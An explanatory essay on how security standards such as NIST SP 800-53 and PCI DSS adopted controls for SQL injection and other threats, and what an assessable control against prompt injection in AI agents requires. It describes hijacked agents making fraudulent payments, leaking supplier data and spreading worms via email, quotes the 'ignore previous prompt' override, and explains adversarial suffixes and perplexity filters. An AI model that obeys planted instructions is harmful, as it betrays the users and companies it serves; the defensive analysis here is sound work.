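# How security standards add controls for new threats, and what a control against prompt injection in AI agents must contain

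## Security controls, baselines and prompt injection

A security standard is a document that sets out protections for computer systems and the organisations that run them, usually with a way of checking that the protections exist and work. Government agencies, industry bodies and international standards organisations write these documents and revise them as new kinds of attack appear. Prompt injection is a recent kind of attack on software built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model act against the instructions of its developer or user. If the model can only write a reply, the harm is usually limited to a bad reply. Companies now also connect models to email, databases and payment systems, where a bad output can lead to a harmful action such as a wrong payment.

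### One control, from its text to the evidence

A control is a stated technical or organisational protection that an organisation puts in place and that someone can assess. Encryption on laptops is a control, and so is a rule that two people must sign large payments. A control catalogue is the full list of controls from which organisations choose. The best-known is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, a web page of the US programme that clears cloud services for federal use, lists 131 controls and control enhancements in the catalogue's access-control family alone.

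One control in NIST's catalogue is least privilege, number AC-6. The idea, which is older than the catalogue, is that a user or program should have only the access its task needs. NIST states this in a single sentence that covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". That wording was published before AI agents were in common use, but it fits them well. The control also has ten optional additions, called enhancements. One requires a log of every use of a privileged function. Another stops software that the organisation has named from running with higher privileges than the person who started it. A third requires a periodic review of who has which privileges, but leaves blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, for how often and for which roles. One organisation can therefore meet the requirement with a monthly review and another with a review every three years.

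A baseline is the minimum set of controls from the catalogue for a class of systems. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an unofficial online copy of the catalogue, lists AC-6 (least privilege) in the moderate and high baselines only, so an agency can meet the low baseline without it. NIST treats each baseline as a starting point, which the organisation tailors to its own mission and threats.

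When many organisations run the same kind of system, they can share their tailoring as an overlay, which is a published adjustment of a baseline. NIST's *Overlay Overview* describes an overlay as a set of controls, enhancements and parameter values with broad support for specific circumstances, and says it may add, modify or eliminate controls. An overlay for AI agents could, for example, add AC-6 to the low baseline and set its review frequency to "every 30 days". Any community of interest may write an overlay, according to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a webinar on NIST's project to draft overlays for AI.

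What remains is the check. An assessment procedure is the series of steps by which an assessor decides whether a control is in place and works. NIST keeps a companion volume of procedures for the whole catalogue, SP 800-53A, which NIST (2022) last revised in full in January of that year. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapted those procedures for companies and other bodies outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information. Their procedure for least privilege breaks the requirement into eight statements, each of which the assessor has to find true or not:

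- Three concern the blanks. Has the organisation defined which security functions and which security-relevant information need explicit authorisation, and how often it will review privileges?
- Three concern access itself. Does the organisation authorise access only when a task needs it, and has it authorised access to the functions and to the information it listed?
- Two concern upkeep. Do the reviews happen at the stated frequency, and does someone remove or reassign privileges when necessary?

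The assessor's three methods are to examine documents, settings and records, to interview the people responsible, and to test mechanisms by exercising them under specified conditions and comparing what they do with what they should do. For a clerk in a payments department, the evidence might include a list of the clerk's access rights, the system's configuration settings, audit records of the account's activity, dated access reviews and records of removed privileges. The assessor might then log in with the clerk's rights and try to open the payroll. Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the assessor records "other than satisfied" if they could not get enough information.

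Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of methods or documents. An assessment of least privilege may therefore rely only on documents and interviews, or it may also test whether the system blocks unauthorised access. This flexibility is tolerable for access rights, because a permission is either set or not set and a competent test gives the same result when repeated. But a language model can respond differently to two wordings of the same request, so one successful test of its behaviour proves much less.

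NIST periodically reviews the baselines in light of emerging threats and attacks, and puts proposed changes through public review. It also updates the catalogue, and in August 2025 it issued a minor release with three new controls and enhancements. Standards have come to address new threats, including SQL injection, through similar revisions before.

### Guidance, certificates, contracts and law

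AC-6 has the same wording for every organisation, but it is compulsory for some and a suggestion for others, because the text of a control does not determine who has to follow it.

Voluntary guidance binds nobody. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, state that their recommendations are voluntary and lack the force of law. Another example is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that US federal agencies have used in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. It implies nothing about how capable a system is.)

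A certifiable standard contains requirements that an outside body can use to audit an organisation and issue a certificate. Standards bodies call this formal check conformity assessment. The usual example of a certifiable standard is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company can choose not to seek certification, but it may lose customers as a result.

A contract can make a document's requirements binding on the parties that sign it. Under Ross and Pillitteri's procedures, a federal agency writes the assessment requirements into an agreement, and the supplier has to meet them. A law applies without a signed agreement. In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a circular from the Office of Management and Budget make a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls mandatory for federal information systems. NIST only encourages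 state governments and private companies to use the same catalogue.

Whether a new control against prompt injection is worded well enough to assess is a separate question from whether anyone is required to adopt it.

### AI agents and the two routes of attack

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a loop. A program sends the model a prompt, which is the text the model works on. The model's output names a tool and its inputs, for example a database search and a company's name. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop continues until the task is done. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly define agents as systems that receive information from an environment and autonomously execute actions towards a specified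 goal.

The loop matters for security because each turn brings in text from another source. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system and needs only the ability to send queries. An application's developer normally gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user's text follows them. A hostile user writes instructions that compete with the developer's, for example to extract the system prompt or to misuse a tool connected to the model.

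An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the application, by putting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or an email. The user typically does nothing wrong and is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues sort the possible damage into three kinds. An injection can make the system useless to its owner, for instance by sending it into a long, pointless task. It can corrupt the system's work, so that a summary leaves out a source or the agent pursues the attacker's task instead of the user's. It can also leak private data. In one of their examples, a model inside an email program reads a malicious message and forwards the user's mail to the attacker. In a variant, the message makes the model send similar messages to everyone in the address book, so the attack spreads like a worm. Attackers can also hide the instructions in parts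 of a document that people don't see, so an employee who checks the same email may notice nothing.

NIST is revising this taxonomy. The draft successor, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), appeared on 9 November under the same title. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

In their incident guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without direction from its operator or any adversarial source. As worded, this definition excludes an agent hijacked by a malicious email, because an adversary directed it.

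### Why a prompt has no boundary between command and value

Database software had a similar problem and has a clean way out of it. Suppose a program needs to find a supplier's account number. It can send the database this command:

`SELECT account_number FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder. The database first parses the command to work out which table to search, which column to compare and what to return. It receives the supplier's name separately, as a value. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database only compares the name with the entries in that column, whatever characters the name contains. SQL injection happens when a programmer instead pastes the name straight into the command text, where certain punctuation can turn part of the name into part of the command.

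A language model has no counterpart to the placeholder. Software cuts all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them in one sequence: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the email the agent has just opened. From that sequence the model computes a probability for each possible next token,

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n),$$

and the output grows one token at a time. The formula has no separate slot for instructions and another for data. Any earlier token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. In the words of Vassilev and colleagues, generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

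Developers try to mark the difference by putting tags around outside text, or by training the model to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. These measures can help, but the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. The model tends to follow them because of its training, and no parser enforces them. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that existing mitigations do not protect fully against all attack techniques, and suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model receives untrusted input.

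Better tags alone also may not reproduce the database solution, because a supplier's name never needs to influence what a query does, while an agent has no reason to read an email that can't influence what it does. "Please send the receipt to our new office" is both information and a request, and whether to act on it depends on who wrote it and what they are entitled to ask, which can't be determined from its grammar. The model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so a control that relies on the model alone has none either. Ordinary software around the model can still enforce firm limits, for instance by refusing to run a tool with certain inputs.

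### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which leads to the wrong tests. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. The harm lies in what the model produces. In indirect prompt injection, the problem is that an outsider gave the order, and the requested action itself may be ordinary. Paying an invoice, for example, is harmless in itself, so a model that refuses every dangerous request has no reason to refuse that one.

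Jailbreak and prompt injection techniques overlap. An attacker can plant a jailbreak inside a document to help an injection succeed, and hostile users rely on many of the same tricks for both. But a good score on a jailbreak test is only weak evidence that a system resists injection. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly list separate test suites, with HarmBench and several others for jailbreaks, and AgentDojo for testing whether malicious data from a tool can hijack an agent.

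### An accounts-payable agent

A company might use an agent to handle its suppliers' bills. The agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, looks up supplier records in the company's database, sends email, and prepares payments by entering the payee, the amount and the bank account. For assessing the agent's risks, content counts as untrusted if someone other than the agent's operator or an authorised user could have written or altered it. An action counts as consequential if it sends data out, spends money, changes records or is hard to reverse.

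| Part of the agent's work | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's standing instructions | Trusted | Only the company's administrators can edit them |
| Requests from finance staff | Trusted | They come from authorised users who have logged in |
| Supplier emails and attachments | Untrusted | Anyone who knows the address can write to it |
| Invoices | Untrusted | The supplier wrote them, or someone posing as the supplier |
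| Supplier records | Partly untrusted | Some fields hold text that suppliers provided themselves |
| Looking up a record | Not consequential | It stays inside the company and changes nothing |
| Sending an email | Consequential | It sends data out, and nobody can reliably recall it |
| Preparing a payment | Consequential | It changes financial records and can lead to a loss of money |

The supplier records are the easiest entry to get wrong because they are stored in the company's own database and so look safe. A name or note that an employee copied from a supplier's form is still the supplier's text. An email from a long-standing supplier is also untrusted, since a criminal may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

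Now suppose an invoice carries hidden instructions to use a different bank account. The agent opens the invoice, looks up the supplier and prepares a payment to the attacker. The instructions could instead make the agent look up other suppliers' bank details and email them out, which turns a harmless lookup into a leak.

An assessor could find that this agent satisfies all eight statements on least privilege. The agent needs to read supplier records, send email and prepare payments, the company has authorised each of these, and somebody reviews the list on schedule. Least privilege still helps, because an agent without access to the payroll cannot leak it. But both attacks use only permissions that the agent needs for its job, and AC-6 does not address whose text triggered the payment.

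## How earlier threats became required controls, 1998 to 2025

SQL injection also relied on permissions that the program needed for its job. Its documented history usually starts with *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article that the pseudonymous researcher rain.forest.puppy (1998) published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998. The article showed how a website visitor could add commands to those the site sent to its database. The attacker needed no database password, because the web page had already logged in with its own. A colleague had reported this to Microsoft, which, according to the article, replied that it was not a problem.

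### A repair that an assessor can check

One example in the article is a phone directory. The web page takes whatever the visitor types and pastes it into a command in place of the marker:

`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=%phonenum%`

A visitor who types `5551212 select * from table1` into a phone number field can turn one database command into two valid ones, and the database runs both. Some of Microsoft's software partly defended against this by doubling every quotation mark in a visitor's text, so that the visitor could not close the quoted value early and add a command. This did not protect phone numbers entered as numeric values, because those have no quotation marks around them.

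rain.forest.puppy listed several repairs, such as checking that a number consists only of digits. The one the article ranked best was to keep the commands in the database and pass the visitor's text to them as parameters. Programmers now usually do this with a parameterised query, the placeholder method already shown with the supplier's account number. If the phone directory used one and a visitor typed the attack above, the database would try to read the whole string as a phone number and return an error or no match. It would never parse the second `select` as a command.

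A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. One sample file that came with Microsoft's web server let the visitor choose the name of a new table, so a programmer would have to protect that page differently, for instance by accepting only names from a fixed list. A stored command is also vulnerable to injection if it pastes its parameters into another command.

An assessor can check this protection by reading the code, because it does not depend on what attackers type. At each place where the program sends a command to the database, the assessor looks at whether outside text goes in as a value or as part of the command, and two competent assessors should agree on the answer. The number of such places is finite, but the assessor has to check them all. One query with outside text pasted into it is enough for an attack, even among four hundred safe ones. To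 judge an input filter, the assessor has to think of attacks and try them, and a filter that stops a thousand may let the next one through.

### From a volunteers' list to a card-industry rule

The wider family of flaws that includes SQL injection first appeared on a widely used list four years later. On 13 January 2003 the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a group of volunteers, published its first Top Ten of web application flaws. Williams (2003) had posted the press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, to a mailing list the night before. In it, an editor of the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities said the Top Ten would let customers ask vendors for "a minimum set of expectations". SQL injection had no entry of its own. *UOTD* (Frank, 2003), a post to a web developers' list, gives the ten headings, which include "Command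 Injection Flaws" and "Unvalidated Parameters".

OWASP could not require anyone to follow the list, and its *Top 10 2004* (2004) presents the second edition as an "awareness document". The card industry could impose security requirements because merchants must accept the card brands' terms to take cards. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), known as PCI DSS, is dated 15 December 2004. Its requirement 6.5 refers developers to OWASP's guidelines and lists ten kinds of flaw to prevent, including "Injection flaws (e.g., SQL injection)". Businesses handling cards were supposed to comply by June 2005, according to Computerworld's *Analysts* (2006).

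On 7 September 2006, five card brands announced a joint body, the PCI Security Standards Council, and a new version of the standard. Rasmussen (2006) relayed the announcement in *New PCI Security Standards & Council*. The old version would lapse at the end of that year. The main addition, requirement 6.6, called for merchants either to have a specialist organisation review all the custom code in each web-facing application or to install an application firewall, which inspects visitors' requests and blocks those that look like attacks. A note made this a "best practice" until 30 June 2008 and a requirement after that.

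Grossman (2006), whose company WhiteHat Security sold website scanning, estimated the cost of the first option. The estimate assumed that 50,000 websites took cards and that each would have one review a year, taking 267 hours and costing $40,000. That came to $2 billion a year and 6,675 full-time reviewers. Grossman called this "gorilla math", and the number of websites was a guess, but the result helps explain why the standard offered a cheaper option. It also shows that any new control is limited in practice by whether people are available to assess it.

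In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls* (2008), Ristic, who created the widely used firewall ModSecurity, worried that most organisations would choose the cheaper option, a firewall, because it was quicker than a review, although they needed both. The Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) also describes using both as the ideal, but accepts either one because of cost and complexity. It reports that investigators of card thefts often found that the attack had started at a web application, "through SQL injection in particular".

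The wording of 6.6 also caused trouble because, read literally, it seemed to require an outside firm to read every line of custom code. About two months before the deadline, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Issues Information Supplements* announced four ways to satisfy the review option. By October 2008, the Council's guidance accepted a properly used automated scanner or a qualified internal team separate from the developers. The requirement that took effect was therefore much easier to meet than the industry had understood it to be in 2006.

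The instructions for assessors became specific even later. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures, v1.2.1* (2009), the entry on injection mentions only validating input, so that user data cannot change the meaning of a command. The Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures, Version 2.0* (2010) adds "utilize parameterized queries", almost twelve years after the *Phrack* article recommended parameters. Even then, assessors working under requirement 6.5 had to examine the company's development processes, interview developers and verify that processes existed to prevent the flaw. They did not have to read the queries, although that would have been a definite check.

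A note in the 2009 version made each update of the OWASP guide binding, so a new threat could enter the standard without a new edition. This also meant that a volunteer group could change merchants' obligations. The 2010 version referred instead to current best practices from several sources, which is more flexible but less precise.

### Skimming scripts on payment pages

The next threat to online card payments bypassed the database. A modern payment page loads scripts, small programs that run in the customer's browser, many of them from other companies. If attackers can alter one script, it can copy card details as the customer types them and send them elsewhere, while the payment goes through normally. A firewall in front of the merchant's server is unlikely to detect the theft, because the stolen data goes from the customer's browser to the attacker's server.

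The best-known case is British Airways, which announced a breach on 6 September 2018. Attackers had altered a script on the airline's website and collected card details from 21 August to 5 September. Security companies had described similar attacks by 2016, but this breach made the threat famous.

The Council responded with PCI DSS version 4.0, published on 31 March 2022. The founders still controlled the standard, but merchants, banks and vendors commented on drafts as participating organisations in several rounds from 2019. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* attributes two new requirements to merchants' growing reliance on external scripts.

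Requirement 6.4.3 covers which scripts are allowed on the page. As quoted by Source Defense, a company that sells script protection, it requires the merchant to have a method to confirm that each script is authorised, a method to assure each script's integrity, and an inventory of all scripts with a written justification for each. One way to assure integrity is to use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the approved file. The page includes the hash, and the browser blocks any script that doesn't match it.

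Under Requirement 11.6.1, the merchant must regularly examine the payment page and its HTTP headers (instructions sent with the page) as a customer's browser receives them, and alert staff to unauthorised changes. The default interval is a week, though a merchant can justify a different one with a risk analysis. Checking the page as received covers a gap in the first requirement, since an attacker who controls the merchant's own server may be able to replace both the script and its hash. A weekly check could still have left the British Airways attackers undetected for several days.

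S4E's *Comprehensive Guide to PCI-DSS Client-Side Security* reproduces the note that both requirements were best practice until 31 March 2025 and mandatory after that. It also gives the objective of 6.4.3, that unauthorised code must not be present in the page as the browser displays it. Version 4.0 lets an organisation meet some requirements by its own method if it can show an assessor that the method achieves the stated objective. This allows better techniques, but the assessor has to judge whether an unfamiliar method works.

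As in 2008, the Council eased the two requirements about two months before they took effect, even though merchants had had three years' notice. Blackfoot UK's *PCI DSS v4.0* notes that on 30 January 2025 the Council issued a new self-assessment form for merchants that outsource all card handling to a payment provider. The new form dropped both requirements and instead had these merchants confirm that their sites were not susceptible to script attacks. Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Spot and Stop E-Skimming Before It Hijacks Your Customers* therefore describes the requirements as mandatory for merchants that use the two longer forms. The Council's detailed guidance, *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025), is dated March 2025, the month of the deadline.

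### How the general catalogues change

Five companies control PCI DSS, which protects one kind of data. Far more people have a say in the general catalogues, which cover every kind of organisation.

ISO/IEC 27002 is the international catalogue of controls that accompanies the certifiable standard ISO/IEC 27001. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission maintains it. National standards bodies propose changes, send experts to draft them, and comment and vote on successive drafts. To pass the main ballot, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.

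The committee published one edition in October 2013 and the next in February 2022. The new edition has 93 controls, down from 114, mostly because the committee merged old ones. Eleven are new:

- threat intelligence, security for cloud services, and the readiness of computer systems to keep a business running;
- monitoring of premises, and monitoring of systems for unusual activity;
- configuration management, deletion of information, data masking, and prevention of data leaks;
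- web filtering and secure coding.

Secure coding became a separate control more than 23 years after the *Phrack* article, although the earlier edition of ISO/IEC 27002 had covered secure development in general terms. ISO/IEC 27002 is only guidance, so its new controls reached certified organisations through the October 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, which they had until 31 October 2025 to adopt. They can leave out a control if they justify the decision.

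NIST decides what goes into SP 800-53, the American catalogue of controls. Anyone may propose a control, and NIST reviews every comment but does not have to accept any, according to its *SP 800-53 Comment Site FAQ*. According to NIST's *More Information*, the agency turns a suggestion it takes up into a "candidate" and opens it to public comment, normally for 30 to 90 days. It then resolves the comments, lets users preview the result and issues the release.

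Revision 5 of SP 800-53 took four years and seven months, from NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2016) on 23 February 2016 to the final text on 23 September 2020. NIST planned to publish a first draft on 28 March 2017, but announced three days later that an internal review was delaying it (NIST, 2017), and the draft appeared on 15 August. Weber (2019), in *Key cybersecurity initiatives stall amid prolonged OMB review of NIST document*, reported in October 2019 that the White House budget office had been reviewing the next draft since the beginning of the year, and that the delay affected projects including the Pentagon's planned certification scheme for contractors. Six other NIST publications were also held up. "There are so many dependencies on 800-53," NIST's Ron Ross said in C4ISRNET's *Many government cybersecurity how-to manuals are delayed* (2019). NIST released the draft on 16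 March 2020, six months before the final text (*SP 800-53 Rev. 5 (Draft)*, 2020).

One result was a new family of controls for supply-chain risk, the danger that a supplier's hardware, software or service introduces a weakness or a deliberate attack. The previous revision had a single main control for this, SA-12, and NIST's *Summary of Significant Changes* traces the family back to it. A federal circular gives agencies a year from publication to make existing systems meet NIST's standards, so the new family became binding on agencies around September 2021.

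NIST has since added a control much faster. In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to gain access to US officials' email accounts. In October NIST proposed a new control on the systems that verify identities and issue access tokens, with a two-week comment period, and it issued the final text on 7 November as part of Release 5.1.1. But NIST did not put the control in any baseline. "We're not saying you have to do it, but it's good advice," NIST's Victoria Yan Pillitteri told Federal News Network. NIST (2023) also allowed organisations to defer the changes until Release 6.0.0, which had no date.

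Release 5.2.0 followed the same pattern in 2025. MeriTalk reports that an executive order of 6 June gave NIST until 2 September to add guidance on deploying software patches safely. The running log in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016) lists a draft on 22 July, the end of comments on 5 August, a preview on 22 August and the final release on 27 August. According to NIST, the additions cover a standard format for security logs, analysis of what caused a failed update, and the design of systems to survive attacks. The assessment procedures changed to match, but NIST (2025) confirms that the baselines did not.

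The two minor releases added controls, although NIST's published criteria limit minor releases to corrections that introduce no new technical requirements. The criteria also call for a major release every two years, but NIST has not issued one since 2020.

### What sets the pace

The time for each case in the table runs from the threat's first prominent public description, or from the start of the revision if the threat has no clear starting date.

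| Control | Starting point | Published | Binding from | Start to publication | Publication to binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure coding against SQL injection (PCI DSS 6.5) | *Phrack* article, 25 December 1998 | 15 December 2004 | June 2005 | 6 years | 6 months |
| Code review or firewall (PCI DSS 6.6) | *Phrack* article, 25 December 1998 | 7 September 2006 | 30 June 2008 | 7 years 8 months | 1 year 10 months |
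| Payment-page scripts (PCI DSS 6.4.3 and 11.6.1) | British Airways announcement, 6 September 2018 | 31 March 2022 | 31 March 2025 | 3 years 7 months | 3 years |
| Eleven new controls (ISO/IEC 27002) | Previous edition, October 2013 | February 2022 | 31 October 2025, for certified organisations | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Supply-chain family (SP 800-53 Revision 5) | Call for comments, 23 February 2016 | 23 September 2020 | About September 2021, for federal agencies | 4 years 7 months | 1 year |
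| Identity providers (SP 800-53 Release 5.1.1) | Microsoft's disclosure, July 2023 | 7 November 2023 | Not in a baseline | 4 months | None set |
| Software patches (SP 800-53 Release 5.2.0) | Executive order, 6 June 2025 | 27 August 2025 | Not in a baseline | Under 3 months | None set |

The payment-card cases followed similar steps. Someone publicly described the attack and, for SQL injection, a good fix. A body that could impose terms on merchants then wrote a requirement and gave them time to prepare. As the deadline approached, it had to clarify the requirement and make it easier for some merchants to meet. For SQL injection, OWASP's list came between the public description and the requirement, and OWASP later published a list for language models too.

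An outside deadline helps, since NIST finished Release 5.2.0 six days before the date in the executive order. Keeping the change small also helps. Revision 5 replaced the whole catalogue at once, so a dispute over any part could delay the supply-chain controls, whereas the later releases put only a few controls out for comment. But nobody has to adopt the quickest additions. The last two rows show how many months NIST took to publish advice, so comparing them directly with the years PCI DSS took to bind merchants would be misleading.

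Standards bodies have reasonable grounds for moving slowly. A baseline applies to organisations with very different systems and budgets, and each change requires new plans, new evidence and new training for assessors. Other documents copy or cite the text, so errors spread. A hurried requirement can also mandate the wrong technique. PCI DSS Requirement 6.6 let companies install a web application firewall instead of reviewing their code for flaws, and a company that had bought a firewall to comply had less reason to pay for a review.

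The case for waiting is weaker when a sound fix already exists. Query parameters, which prevent SQL injection, were available in 1998, and the years before the first requirement don't seem to have produced a better answer. Websites stayed exposed in the meantime. About a decade after the *Phrack* article, a nomination for the Pwnie Awards, an annual set of security prizes, noted that automated SQL injection attacks had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites in one year. Waiting is usually more useful after a requirement is published, because organisations can read it and prepare.

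Prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, so there is more reason to be cautious about naming a technique than there was for SQL injection. That caution does not justify leaving the threat out of the standards. NIST can publish a control outside the baselines first and add it to one later, or specify it in an overlay, as it is now doing for AI agents. A requirement that names one kind of product is riskier, because companies may keep buying the product to comply after attackers have learned to get past it.

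## From the first reports of prompt injection to the first baseline requirements, 2022 to 2025

Preamble, a small AI security company, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it command injection. The attack became widely known in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. In one, Goodside told OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and write "Haha pwned!!", which GPT-3 did.

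The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022 in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The name refers to SQL injection and suggests that a similar fix might exist. He published a second post, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, four days later.

The first prompt injection attacks did little harm. Twitter users took over a bot that the jobs site Remoteli.io had set up to reply to posts about remote work, and made it write absurd claims and threats. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied attacks that make a model pursue a different goal and attacks that make it reveal its developer's instructions. They found the first kind easier. In all these cases, the attacker typed directly into the application, and the model could only write text.

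### Instructions planted in other people's content

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, first posted in February 2023) removed both limits and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". In the attacks it describes, the attacker never uses the application. One target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in the user's browser. The researchers hid instructions in a page of their own, and the chatbot then tried to obtain the user's real name from the conversation and put it in a link that would send it to the attacker.

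They also built test applications in which a model could search the web, read and send email, and store notes. In one attack, a planted instruction made the model fetch further commands from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the commands after the initial injection. In another, the model saved the malicious instruction in its notes and came under the attacker's control again in a later session. A third attack spread by email, like the worm in NIST's taxonomy.

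The researchers demonstrated that each attack could work, but they did not measure how often, and they simulated the tools in their own applications. Still, the demonstrations changed what a protection has to cover. A company can ban or prosecute a hostile user, and it can check what users type, but these measures do not help when an honest employee asks for a summary of a page that contains malicious instructions.

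### Risks, techniques and weaknesses

OWASP, the volunteer group behind the web application list, published its first Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications on 1 August 2023, less than eleven months after Willison's post. Prompt injection ranked first. The contributors had collected 43 candidate threats and voted on them, so the order reflects expert opinion rather than a count of incidents.

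The entry covered direct and indirect injection, but it used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, which helped spread the confusion between the two terms. It acknowledged that there is no foolproof way to prevent injection inside the model. It therefore mostly recommended measures in the surrounding system: giving the model minimal access to other systems, having a person approve privileged operations such as sending email, keeping outside content separate from the user's prompt, and treating the model as an untrusted user.

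MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains two catalogues that also describe prompt injection. One of them, ATLAS, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies. It has an entry for prompt injection, divided into direct and indirect, and a separate one for jailbreaks. A security team can use it to trace an attack from the first malicious email to the stolen data and decide where to look for signs of it.

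The other catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies flaws in products. MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in November 2024. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that data from the developer's instructions. People who report vulnerabilities can now give such flaws a common label, which makes them easier to count and compare. But the title of CWE-1427 follows the pattern of the entry for SQL injection and implies that input can be properly neutralized. That is possible for database queries, but nobody has found a method that works reliably for prompts.

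None of the three is a control. A control needs someone responsible for it, a defined set of systems it applies to, and a condition that an assessor can find true or false. Ranking prompt injection first provides none of these, but OWASP's advice on human approval comes close. To turn that advice into a control, a standards body would have to define which operations are privileged, say who may approve them, and require the assessor to check that the software cannot carry them out without approval.

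### The Australian manual

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, maintains the Information Security Manual, a catalogue of controls that it now updates every few months. The agency's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) describes the manual as "considered advice". The manual carries more weight for federal agencies, because the government's security requirements include authorising systems in accordance with it, according to *Privacy protection and security*, official guidance on the use of AI.

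The Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2024 Changes* (2024) introduced two controls for applications built on language models, 21 months after prompt injection got its name. The first, ISM-1923, recommended that developers mitigate the OWASP Top 10 for such applications. Prompt injection was first on that list, so this one-sentence control brought the threat into a government catalogue. However, it set no threshold for "mitigated", which is the difficult part. A developer could arguably meet the control by adding one line to the system prompt or by removing the agent's access to email.

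The second control, ISM-1924, was far more specific. Its original version, still in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025) in June 2025, calls for applications to check the "sentence perplexity" of what users type to catch adversarial suffixes that attackers use to obtain sensitive or harmful content. These are strings, usually gibberish, that an attacker's software finds by trial and error and adds to a forbidden request so that the model answers it.

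### How a perplexity check works

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, the text is predictable and its perplexity is low. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If gibberish replaces the last three tokens and their probabilities fall to 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0002, the perplexity rises to about 560. A filter that blocks text with a perplexity above 100 would pass the first phrase and stop the second.

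Perplexity does not measure what a text means or what it is for. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad", which means the opposite, has 237. The misspelled "This film is goodd" has 1,045.

There was reasonably good evidence that the control worked against gibberish suffixes. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on five small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Without a defence, 20-token suffixes broke through the restrictions of two of the models, Guanaco in 96% of attempts and Vicuna in 79%. The filter caught nearly all of these suffixes.

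The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, in which software searched for suffixes that were both effective and unsurprising. These almost always got past a filter that scored the whole prompt. A stricter filter, which scored the prompt in stretches of ten tokens, let through only about 20%, and at that pass rate the suffixes barely worked. Shorter suffixes of ten tokens did better, succeeding in 52% of attempts without a filter, and 32% of them passed the stricter filter.

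The filter also stopped harmless text. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ordinary instructions, the stricter version flagged 9% on average and 16% with the Guanaco model. They considered rejecting about one legitimate request in ten untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

The choice of threshold matters more for prompt injection. The threshold was the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Every request in that collection therefore passed the filter, which was built to detect strange text rather than harmful requests in good English.

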